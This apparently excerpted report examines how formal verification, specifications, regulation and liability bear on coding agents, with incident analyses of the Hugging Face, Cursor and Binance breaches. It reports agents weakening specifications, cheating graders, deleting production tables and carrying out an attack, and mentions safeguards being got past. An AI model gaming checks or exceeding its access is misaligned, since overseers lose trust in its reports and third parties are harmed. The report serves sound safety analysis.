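When a specification is in ordinary language, someone has to judge whether the code meets it, and that judgement can be wrong. In formal verification, a programmer states the requirement in mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. This can rule out flaws that tests miss, but only if the specification covers them.

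### Sorting a list

Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a list of numbers, and the developer specifies only that the output must be in order (out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j). A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The agent could therefore give a valid proof that this useless program meets the specification.

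The specification must also require every value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, a program could drop one of the 3s from 3, 1, 3, return 1, 3, and still satisfy the specification.

A proof has to cover lists of every length, so it can't check each list separately. Suppose the program sorts numbers by inserting each in its place in a list that is already in order. The proof shows that an insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number. An empty list is already sorted, and if the program correctly sorts every list of n numbers, one more insertion sorts every list of n + 1. The program is therefore correct for lists of any length.

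### Why the checker need not trust the agent

A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, every proof reduces to small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, argues for a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely.

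The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. For this reason, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up a step, the kernel rejects it and the agent must try again. Even an agent under an attacker's control can't get a false theorem past a correct kernel.

The agent can still cheat by weakening the specification or by adding the conclusion as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Someone therefore has to keep the specification where the agent can't edit it and check which axioms the proof uses.

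Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, the Lean project (2026) fixed a flaw in its kernel that could cause it to accept a malicious proof of a false statement. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't share that flaw, though it had recently had one of its own. In its June 2026 slides, the Lean project encouraged people to build more independent kernels, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

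### A security property and its hidden assumptions

Suppose the developer with the login code wants a proof that it never accepts a forged or expired session. Each user's token carries a signature and an expiry time, so a specification might require, for every token t:

accept(t) → signed(t, K) and now < expiry(t)

Under this specification, the code accepts a token only if its signature matches the key K and it has not expired. A program that rejects every token meets the specification because it never accepts an invalid one. The developer also has to require the code to accept every token that has a valid signature and has not expired.

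The formula assumes that K is the company's own key. An agent that fell for the signing-key attack could prove the formula just as easily for the attacker's key. The formula also assumes that the server's clock is right, that nobody has stolen the secret used to sign tokens, and that every request goes through this code. An old page that skips the check would let intruders in, and the proof would still be valid.

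The formula also leaves out how long the check takes. De Moura gives the example of encryption software that passes every test but contains a branch that depends on the secret key, so an attacker who measures its timing can learn about the key. A proof can rule out this leak only if the specification forbids it and the mathematical model of the program includes timing.

### What proof used to cost

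seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), is the standard example of the effort machine-checked proof requires. According to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*, its developers finished proving in 2009 that the code met its specification, and later extended the proof to the compiled program and to security properties. Heiser (2026) calls the result "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

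Kleppmann reports that verifying 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work per line of code. At that rate, verifying a 50,000-line business application would take one person more than a century. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than proof would, and that users, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of bugs.

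Kleppmann expects AI to reverse that calculation. If agents write the proofs, companies can afford to verify far more software, and they will have more reason to, because a proof could replace human review of agents' code. The difficult part would then be stating what the code should do. He thinks this is still progress, since writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

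De Moura predicts that engineers will rebuild the world's critical software with proofs included. He leads the development of Lean, the tool he recommends, but his examples are real. His *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026) describes how ten agents built a small verified programming language, with 52 theorems, in a weekend, while he wrote none of the code.

### What agents have proved

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "vericoding" for having a model write code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. Nine models together solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which adds proofs to Rust, and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Dafny and Verus find parts of a proof automatically, while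 Lean needs more of it spelled out. The models had also learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

Those results are dated. They come from old models, and most of the tasks needed a single function and fewer than 100 lines of code. More recent work covers whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repositories whose parts depend on one another. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) had agents choose what to prove about existing software and then prove it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching.

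| Work | Proof language | Size | Result | Who wrote the specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Mostly under 100 lines per task | 82%, 44% and 27% solved by at least one model | People and models, with many machine translations |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | 43 repositories, 2,705 specifications | Best agent completed 27 repositories | Models translated or drafted them; researchers reviewed every one |
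| Syme | Lean | Three codebases | Over 1,200 theorems, and real bugs found in a drone autopilot | Agents |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Rocq | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Proof covering the whole kernel | Researchers directed the design; agents helped write them |

The best agent in the Vero test, Codex with GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 63% of the repositories within the 90-minute limit. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight repositories. Any unproved specification could hide a bug, so the share of repositories finished is the figure that matters for verified software. The missing proofs tended to depend on a few shared facts about the whole repository that the agent had not found. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

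Agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications but ran less efficiently. This was legitimate because the specifications included no speed requirement.

The xv6 proof is the most impressive of these results. It starts from the machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler, and it covers several processors running at once and power failures at any moment. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. It took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If both researchers worked full time, that is about 15 minutes of human work per line of code, compared with half a day for seL4. The two kernels and their theorems differ too much for an exact comparison, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap.

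The researchers planned the proof, helped design its specifications and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 240 for each line of the kernel. Rocq checks the proofs, so the researchers didn't have to read them, but they did have to make sure that the theorem was worth proving.

### When the theorem is the wrong one

That was hard even for two experts. Early in the project, agents would change a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until the specification guaranteed nothing useful. The researchers reduced the problem by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files agents should not edit.

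Only when the researchers asked, near the end of the project, whether every part was finished did they learn from an agent that the theorem about surviving a crash was vacuous. It assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, instead of the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. The final theorem does cover files that survive a power failure.

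The theorem's plain-language description can also mislead. The researchers proved "process isolation", meaning that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. They did not prove that one program can't read or leak another's data, which many people would expect "process isolation" to include. The theorem would also hold for a kernel that never prints anything, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output.

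In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) regards checking specifications as the central obstacle. Tests can show that code is wrong, but only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet an empty list always satisfied it. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require every shared element to appear in the result.

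An automated check found that mistake. It takes examples with known correct outputs and tests whether the specification accepts them, then alters the outputs and tests whether the specification rejects them. For sorting, the correct output for 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3. A specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts that list but also accepts an empty one, which shows that the specification is incomplete. The check works only if the examples include the case that matters and the alterations resemble real mistakes.

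Users can also judge examples more easily than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several versions of a program and looks for inputs that give different results. The user then chooses the right result. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged the AI's code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it is weak evidence about specifying a whole login system.

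### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Even when the theorem is right, a verified program depends on code that the proof doesn't cover. De Moura reports that Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance and proved that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte returns the original. (Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a program that didn't compress anything.)

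In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the converted library. A Claude agent, which wasn't told that the code had proofs, ran more than 105 million automated tests with malformed and random input. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a small hostile file could crash the program through its archive reader, which had no proofs. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

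The article compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers who tested it in 2011 found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2017. They found bugs in verified systems at the boundaries of the proof: the specifications, the assumptions about surrounding software and the verification tools.

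The xv6 proof relies on a formal description of the processor, which also had a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it because it blocked one of their proofs. A mistake that made the proof easier might have gone unnoticed.

These findings support verification more than they undermine it. Attackers would have to look outside the proved code for a way in, and defenders would know where to concentrate their tests. But a company that advertises "verified" software should say which parts it has verified and what it assumes about the rest.

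### Software that nobody can specify

Mike Dodds, who works on formal verification at Galois, thinks that once proofs are easy to produce, people will soon run out of things to prove. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are unusual because people broadly agree on what they should do. He says most other software has no coherent specification, and he doubts anyone could write one. When he asks clients whether a system should allow some behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it.

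Dodds's main example is the PDF format, which has a well-maintained public standard. Many real PDF files break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way, because users blame the reader if a file won't open. Galois spent several years formalising the format, but the resulting specification matched neither the behaviour of existing readers nor any agreed view of correct behaviour. AI could make proofs easy to produce without solving this problem, because, as Dodds argues, it can't tell people what they should want the software to do.

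One reply is to prove only the critical parts. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used AI provers on cryptographic code already in production, taking the mathematical definitions from existing libraries. A login system could have a proof for its token check and ordinary tests for the rest. Dodds would probably accept this, since he praises Rust's automatic check, which rules out memory errors without a specification of what the program is for.

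Proving components separately does not by itself establish how they behave together. De Moura argues that components with proofs against a shared specification are correct by construction when combined. In a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. Both can be right, because de Moura's guarantee covers only properties in the shared specification. For example, separate proofs of the login code and the billing code don't guarantee that the two agree on who a user is unless the specification requires it.

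A programmer can also use a simple reference program as the specification instead of writing a full list of requirements. De Moura suggests that a person and a model write a slow version that is obviously correct, then the model writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. Amazon uses a variant that takes less work for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to AI Engineer (2026), Amazon runs about 100 million random tests every night to compare the production program, written in Rust, with a reference model written in Lean. This is strong testing, but it does not prove that the Rust code is correct. A reference program also would not help with PDF, because the experts would disagree about it.

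The most common reply is that people can review a short specification even when they can't review the code. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. This is sensible, but careful readers can still miss errors in a short specification. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification in their benchmark by hand, and agents' proofs still exposed errors that the review had missed. Reviewers do better with examples of what the specification allows, such as the empty list, than with the formula alone.

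Dodds's argument is stronger for software whose purpose keeps changing than for the small pieces of code that protect the rest of the system. A company may never be able to specify everything its website should do, but it can specify that one customer must not see another's invoices.

### What the agent did while writing the proof

A proof about code does not restrict what the agent does while writing the code. The kernel checks only the finished code, so it would accept the proof even if the agent had deleted a colleague's branch along the way.

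Verification also needs its own enforced limits. In the Vero test, 14% of the best agent's failures to prove a specification were attempts that the grader rejected as cheating. The grader takes only the parts that the agent was allowed to write and puts them in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent gains nothing by changing the specification. Checking a Lean file can also run code that the agent put there, so the check should run in a sandbox that holds no credentials.

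## Requirements in standards, law and company rules

Most companies decide for themselves whether to specify an agent's work, limit its access or prove its code correct. A rule could remove that choice by requiring any of four things.

The law could require a written specification, so the company with the failing login tests would have to record, before the agent started, that the code must reject expired sessions. A rule on permissions would instead require whoever runs the agent to keep the production database password out of its reach. A rule on evidence would require the company to keep test results or a proof that the finished code rejects expired sessions, so that an outsider could inspect them. The law could also let the company choose its method but make it pay if someone gets in with an expired session.

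Specification and permission requirements address different risks. A requirement to specify PocketOS's booking software would not have prevented the loss of its database, and limiting agent permissions would not have fixed the insecure invoice download.

### The precedent in aviation

Aviation has long required both specifications and evidence. Makers of airborne software normally get regulators' approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. The amount of work it requires depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

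| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the login check were Level A software. It accepts a token that is signed and has not expired, so it has two conditions. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the signature check fails and one where only the expiry check fails. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

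At the stricter levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. They write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests run. Code that the tests never run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature that nobody requested. This would expose much of what an agent adds without being asked. It is weaker at finding omissions, such as a missing rule about who owns an invoice, because they leave no untested code.

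Tracing software correctly to its requirements also doesn't fix a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software behaved as designed, but the design let it push the nose down based on a reading from a single faulty sensor.

Two of the standard's ideas would suit coding agents well. First, for the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, which rules out one agent writing the requirement, the code and the tests unsupervised. Second, a company has to establish a tool's reliability only if it relies on the tool's output without checking it, so an unreliable agent could write aircraft code if the code went through all the usual verification.

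The grading is the cheapest part to apply to ordinary software, because a company can reserve the expensive checks for logins, payments and deletion. Full traceability would cost far more. Aircraft software changes slowly, while a web company may release several versions a day and would have to update the affected traces and tests each time. It would also need requirements and tests for the hundreds of outside packages it uses. Agents can draft much of this material, but people still need time to check it independently.

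### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) extends a looser version of the same idea to ordinary hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess each product's security risks in writing, explain how they met each applicable security requirement, and justify leaving out any that doesn't apply. Their files must also describe the product's design and include test reports.

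This amounts to a partial security specification with supporting evidence. The Act doesn't require a formal specification, a trace from each requirement to the code, or a task specification for an agent. Manufacturers of ordinary products can declare compliance on their own responsibility. The list of products that face stricter assessment includes password managers, operating systems and the container software that often confines coding agents, but not the agents themselves.

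Whether the Act covers an agent depends on how the vendor supplies it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's July guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users download or install and generally excludes software that runs remotely. The guidance isn't binding, but on this reading the Act covers Claude Code and Cursor's editor but probably not an agent that customers use only through a website. A remote model counts as part of an installed agent if the same vendor developed it and the agent can't work without it. A model from an unrelated company doesn't count, so the same model could be covered in its maker's agent but not in a competitor's.

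The Act treats software written by an agent like any other software, so the company that sells it is the manufacturer. The Act does not cover a tool that a company builds for itself and never supplies to anyone else.

Two of the security requirements could affect how vendors design agents. A product must have a secure default configuration and must protect data, commands and programs against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". Read literally, the second requirement covers much prompt injection and many oversteps. But each requirement applies only where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes it relevant, and authorities can't enforce either before December 2027. Nobody yet knows whether an agent that approves most of its own actions by default would comply.

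Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents, and flaws that attackers are exploiting, within 24 hours of learning of them, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Organisations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they take part in development, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties also cover products already on the market.

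An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code on a user's system. The delivery of the altered Claude Code extension through Cursor's marketplace on 29 October seems to meet that definition. Accidents can count too, because the manufacturer must state in its first report whether it suspects a malicious act. A manufacturer might not have to report an agent's deletion of a customer's database, however, because a reportable incident must affect the security of the product itself.

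### Paying for defective software

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes the fourth approach. It requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people the product harms, even if the manufacturer was not careless, but it does not prescribe how to write software. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

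The directive reaches more coding agents than the Cyber Resilience Act does, because software is a product here even if customers only use it online. It also covers the software that agents write. Several provisions favour the victim:

- A court must presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can try to rebut this.
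- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that one is likely, and doesn't have to explain how an AI system works.
- A warning is not enough to make a defective product safe, and a contract can't exclude liability to the victim.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which researchers have known about for years.

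However, PocketOS could not have claimed compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers lost data only if its owner didn't use it for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely economic losses by themselves either, so a customer who arrived to find no rental car would have had no claim. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim, unless they could restore the photographs from a backup for free. Businesses, which suffered most of the known accidents with coding agents, have to rely on their contracts and on national law.

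### American guidance, a lawsuit and a draft bill

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in February 2026. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes NIST's work as emphasising identification, authorisation, auditing and controls. NIST's work therefore concerns permissions and records more than specifications. Companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires them to.

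OWASP's guidance is also voluntary but much more concrete. It recommends credentials that last only for the task, automatic checks for edits outside the requested scope, and a human owner for every change an agent makes. Much like DO-178C, it also warns against letting an agent write both security-critical code and the tests for it without independent verification. OWASP doesn't call for a full specification, but checking for out-of-scope edits requires someone to have stated the scope.

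| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Reaches the agent | Reaches software the agent writes | Requires a specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Normal route to approval for aircraft | Only if nobody checks its output | On aircraft | Yes, traced to code and tests |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting now, the rest from December 2027 | If installed | If sold and installed | In part: risks, design and security measures |
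| Liability directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, including online | Yes | No |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| OWASP's guidance | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | No, but it presupposes a stated scope |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, is testing how far liability can go without any such rule. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Because the case concerns a developer's own experiment, any ruling may offer little guidance for cases where a customer gives a finished agent too much access.

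The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable under federal law for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Hugging Face was clearly a third party, but PocketOS might not qualify because it was using the agent itself. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

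### What companies and open-source projects require

Company rules can take effect within days. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required peer review for production access. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after problems with its shopping site, would also require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of that report.

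The first rule is better designed because it depends on what a change could damage. Whether AI helped write a change becomes a poor guide to risk once agents write much of a company's code. A rule based on AI assistance also adds work for senior engineers, whose time is already the scarcest part of review.

Some open-source projects refuse code written by agents. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, followed in 2025, mainly because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code and the legal status of AI output was unsettled. Neither ban is chiefly a security measure, and both rely on contributors' honesty, but they spare volunteers from reviewing large numbers of plausible-looking patches. The Linux kernel project accepts AI-generated code if a person takes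 responsibility for it and discloses the tool.

### Objections to mandatory rules

Critics of mandatory rules expect companies to produce the required documents without improving safety. An agent can generate a specification in seconds, and the user may never read it in full, so a law that required only the document would probably lead to many unread specifications.

A case from Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, suggests asking instead for a test that an inspector can repeat, which is harder to fake than a policy document. Three developers had turned off their agents' approval prompts on machines with access to production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary and the deletions were authorised, so the company didn't treat them as security incidents. But nothing would have stopped an agent from deleting an important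 table in the same way. Salomon and colleagues want companies to keep a record of such an exposure open, with a named owner, until someone retests every affected machine and confirms that the deletion fails or needs separate approval.

The objection that regulation burdens small projects is weaker against the European rules than against regulation in general. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free software that its makers don't monetise, and it places no duties on people who only contribute code to someone else's project. A company that builds a free package into its product must check the package, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it develops. This puts the burden on the company that earns money from the code, though maintainers may still have to deal with many more reports.

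Rules can also become outdated. A law written in 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers a year later suggests that a classifier is a better safeguard. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly avoids this problem by requiring results, such as limited damage from an incident, without naming a method. However, a company may not know what is sufficient until regulators or standards bodies specify it.

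Holding companies liable for harm without prescribing methods avoids both the paperwork and the problem of rules going out of date. It works only as far as companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs €50,000 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a €10 million loss. It is worth €100,000 a year to society, but a company that expects to pay less than half of any loss saves money by going without it. A company might expect to pay less than the full loss because victims may never trace a stolen password to the agent that leaked it, or because a small vendor may be unable to pay.

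The argument for a mandatory rule is therefore strongest where harm is irreversible and falls on outsiders, and where an inspector can test compliance directly. A rule that no agent can delete production data and its backups with one credential meets these conditions, unlike a rule that every piece of software have a written specification. Even a system based on liability needs some rules like the first, because courts need a standard for deciding whether an agent was defective. The European directive requires courts to take mandatory cybersecurity requirements into account when they make that decision.

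## How likely a major failure is

The value of a safeguard depends partly on how likely a large loss is without it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk for coding agents. Willison made one of the few forecasts with a date, saying on a podcast in January 2026 that coding-agent security was due a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying the shuttles because they had returned safely.

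Willison sees the same habit in programmers. He said that many people, himself included, run coding agents "practically as root", with almost unlimited power over the machine. Each time nothing goes wrong, he thinks, "oh, it's fine". The worst case he described was the worm that spreads through the packages its victims publish. He also admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that each time it hasn't happened. The January forecast could come true more easily than those earlier ones, because a disaster in coding-agent security need not involve prompt injection.

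In April, Willison told Lenny's Newsletter that the lethal trifecta would probably lead to such a disaster. He repeated the forecast on August 8, after Anthropic published its test results for auto mode, but added that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year" (Willison, 2026). That appears to be his latest assessment, and he wrote it before the Cursor breach and before thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

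### What uneventful sessions prove

Rehberger, the researcher who got past auto mode in August, had already explained in December 2025 why people might miss the danger. His Embrace The Red essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. For example, a developer turns off approval prompts for one urgent job, nothing bad happens, and the developer leaves them off. Colleagues do the same, and soon nobody remembers that it was an exception. Willison (2025) quotes Rehberger's conclusion that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

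Uneventful sessions are some evidence of safety, but they can't rule out rare failures. Suppose a developer has run 1,000 sessions without harm. If one session in 100 caused harm, the chance of such a run would be about one in 23,000, so the developer can rule out failures that common. But if one session in a million caused a disaster, the chance of 1,000 sessions without one would still be 99.9%, so the developer could barely distinguish that rate from zero.

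Everyone's combined experience is more informative than any one user's. With five million sessions a day, a rate of one disaster per million sessions would produce about five a day, and people would have noticed. But a rate of one per ten billion would produce one every five and a half years, and coding agents haven't been in common use long enough to rule that out.

These calculations rely on future sessions resembling past ones, which is a poor assumption for deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the time and the target, and a target becomes more attractive as its agents gain access to more valuable systems. A developer may have seen no incidents in 1,000 sessions only because nobody had tried an attack. Some of those sessions may also have included incidents that nobody detected. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, seems to have gone unnoticed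 for about three months.

Rehberger's argument is a good reply to anyone who takes a lack of incidents so far as proof that rare or deliberate failures won't happen. It doesn't show that a disaster is likely, because people would grow complacent in the same way even if the risk were tiny. Relaxing a rule also isn't always deviance. A company that replaces approval prompts with a classifier because the classifier did better in a controlled test is relying on more than a lack of past incidents.

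### Reasons to expect no disaster

On the same January podcast, Willison himself gave one of the best reasons for optimism. According to StationLM's *Oxide and Friends*, a summary of the episode, he said coding agents work so well because "code is reversible". A developer can use git to undo an agent's bad edit in seconds. Even PocketOS got its database back. Willison added that everything "goes to pieces" once a mistake can't be undone, and stealing money and leaking passwords are mistakes of that kind.

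Defences are also improving. Current models resisted nearly all the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, and all 720 of Trajectory Labs' attempts failed against Claude in auto mode. In January, Willison also predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". He thought the technology already existed and mainly needed to become easier to use. Wide use of good sandboxes would make the disaster he forecast less likely. Sandboxing isn't solved yet, since agents completed noticeably fewer tasks in the strict sandbox that Davidovich and colleagues tested.

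Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and coding agents can find old flaws before attackers do. Binance reported that its anti-fraud controls used more than 100 AI models and had reduced its exposure to illicit funds by 96%. These self-reported figures concern scams and illicit money, so they are weak evidence of how well Binance protected its engineers' computers.

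Many alarming flaws have also led to little loss. In December 2025, Willison was still asking whether anyone would care about prompt injection when no headline case had caused real economic harm. The altered versions of Cline's tool and the Claude Code extension did less damage than they could have because of one attacker's choices and the other's programming errors. A more hostile or more competent attacker could have done much more with the same access.

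*AI as Normal Technology* offers a broader reason for calm. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. This is mainly a view about how society should respond, so someone could accept it and still expect a serious accident, since electricity and the internet have both had many.

### What would count as major

Willison never said how much harm would make his forecast true, so both sides could claim to be right after the same incident. A usable definition needs thresholds for the size of the harm and a test of whether a coding agent caused it:

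- **Loss:** victims permanently lose at least $100 million.
- **People:** someone dies, or at least a million people lose money, private data or an essential service.
- **Spread:** one cause compromises at least 1,000 organisations.
- **Causal role:** without something a coding agent did, or the access it held, the harm would not have happened or would have been far smaller.

To count as major, a failure would have to pass the causal test and reach at least one of the thresholds for loss, people affected or spread. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but setting them in advance stops either side from adjusting them to fit the latest news.

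The attack on Hugging Face clearly passes the causal test, because agents planned it and carried it out. They were part of an experiment with safeguards removed, but they were still language models with tools for executing commands. The attack does not pass the test of scale, because the known harm was limited to some private data, some credentials and a large clean-up.

The role of agents in causing the Cursor breach is less clear. The attacker used credentials exposed in records of agent sessions, but the altered extension ran without an agent. Cursor has not reported losses near any of the thresholds, though that could change if the attacker later uses something stolen from users' machines.

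### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance is large enough to count. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange, the world's largest, on October 29, 2026. The article's title gives the loss in Singapore dollars. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of assets, but even if it recovers all of that, about $3.45 billion will still be missing. The company says it is repaying every customer whose funds were stolen. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies the accusation.

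Some coverage blamed the Binance hack on AI-assisted programming. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, describes how an engineer on Binance's wallet development team tried to install a popular AI coding tool in June. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software on a Mac. The coding tool was not the source of the malware. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

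*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the rest of the attack, based on Binance's own report. In September, the attackers invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and gave the engineer an "assignment" that installed malware on their work computer. On October 20, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the machines of two more employees, one of whom was the engineer from June. That engineer's new computer held a token for deploying software to Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the third engineer's machine, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own code, and emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes.

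Binance has called the hijacked program only an "internal AI tool" and has not publicly named it or explained what it could do. The published facts fit a coding agent, a general assistant or a program for managing computers. The AI coding tool that the engineer wanted in June is a separate product, and nothing connects it to the events of October 20.

The security executive Ori Segal doubts that AI was essential to the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element. He describes the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, as conventional and says, "None of it required a model." Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes an earlier theft that supports his view. In February 2025,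 before coding agents were in common use, thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the interface that displayed its transactions. A huge loss at a cryptocurrency exchange therefore doesn't by itself show that AI was involved.

Still, the AI tool was part of the route to the computer with the deployment token. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had access to more than it should have. Co-chief executive He Yi said on November 28 that the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push this year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. This resembles the pattern Rehberger describes, but it doesn't show that the attackers used those permissions.

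To settle whether the tool caused the theft, Binance would have to say what the tool could do on other employees' computers and whose authority it used. If it was an agent that could run commands there, and the attackers had no other practical way in, the theft would meet the definition of a major failure. If the attackers used it only to look up information, its role was much smaller.

| Incident | Scale | Coding agent's causal role | Major? |
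|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Limited data and credentials | Clear: agents carried out the attack | No |
| Cursor | At most 5,000 people potentially exposed | Partial: records of agent sessions exposed credentials | No, on present evidence |
| Binance | $6.3 billion stolen | Unknown: the AI tool may not have been a coding agent | Not established |

By this definition, Willison's forecast had not come true by early December, though new facts about Binance could change that. If the definition required only a famous incident, with no minimum loss, the forecast could reasonably be said to have come true in July at Hugging Face.

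### Why failures can happen together

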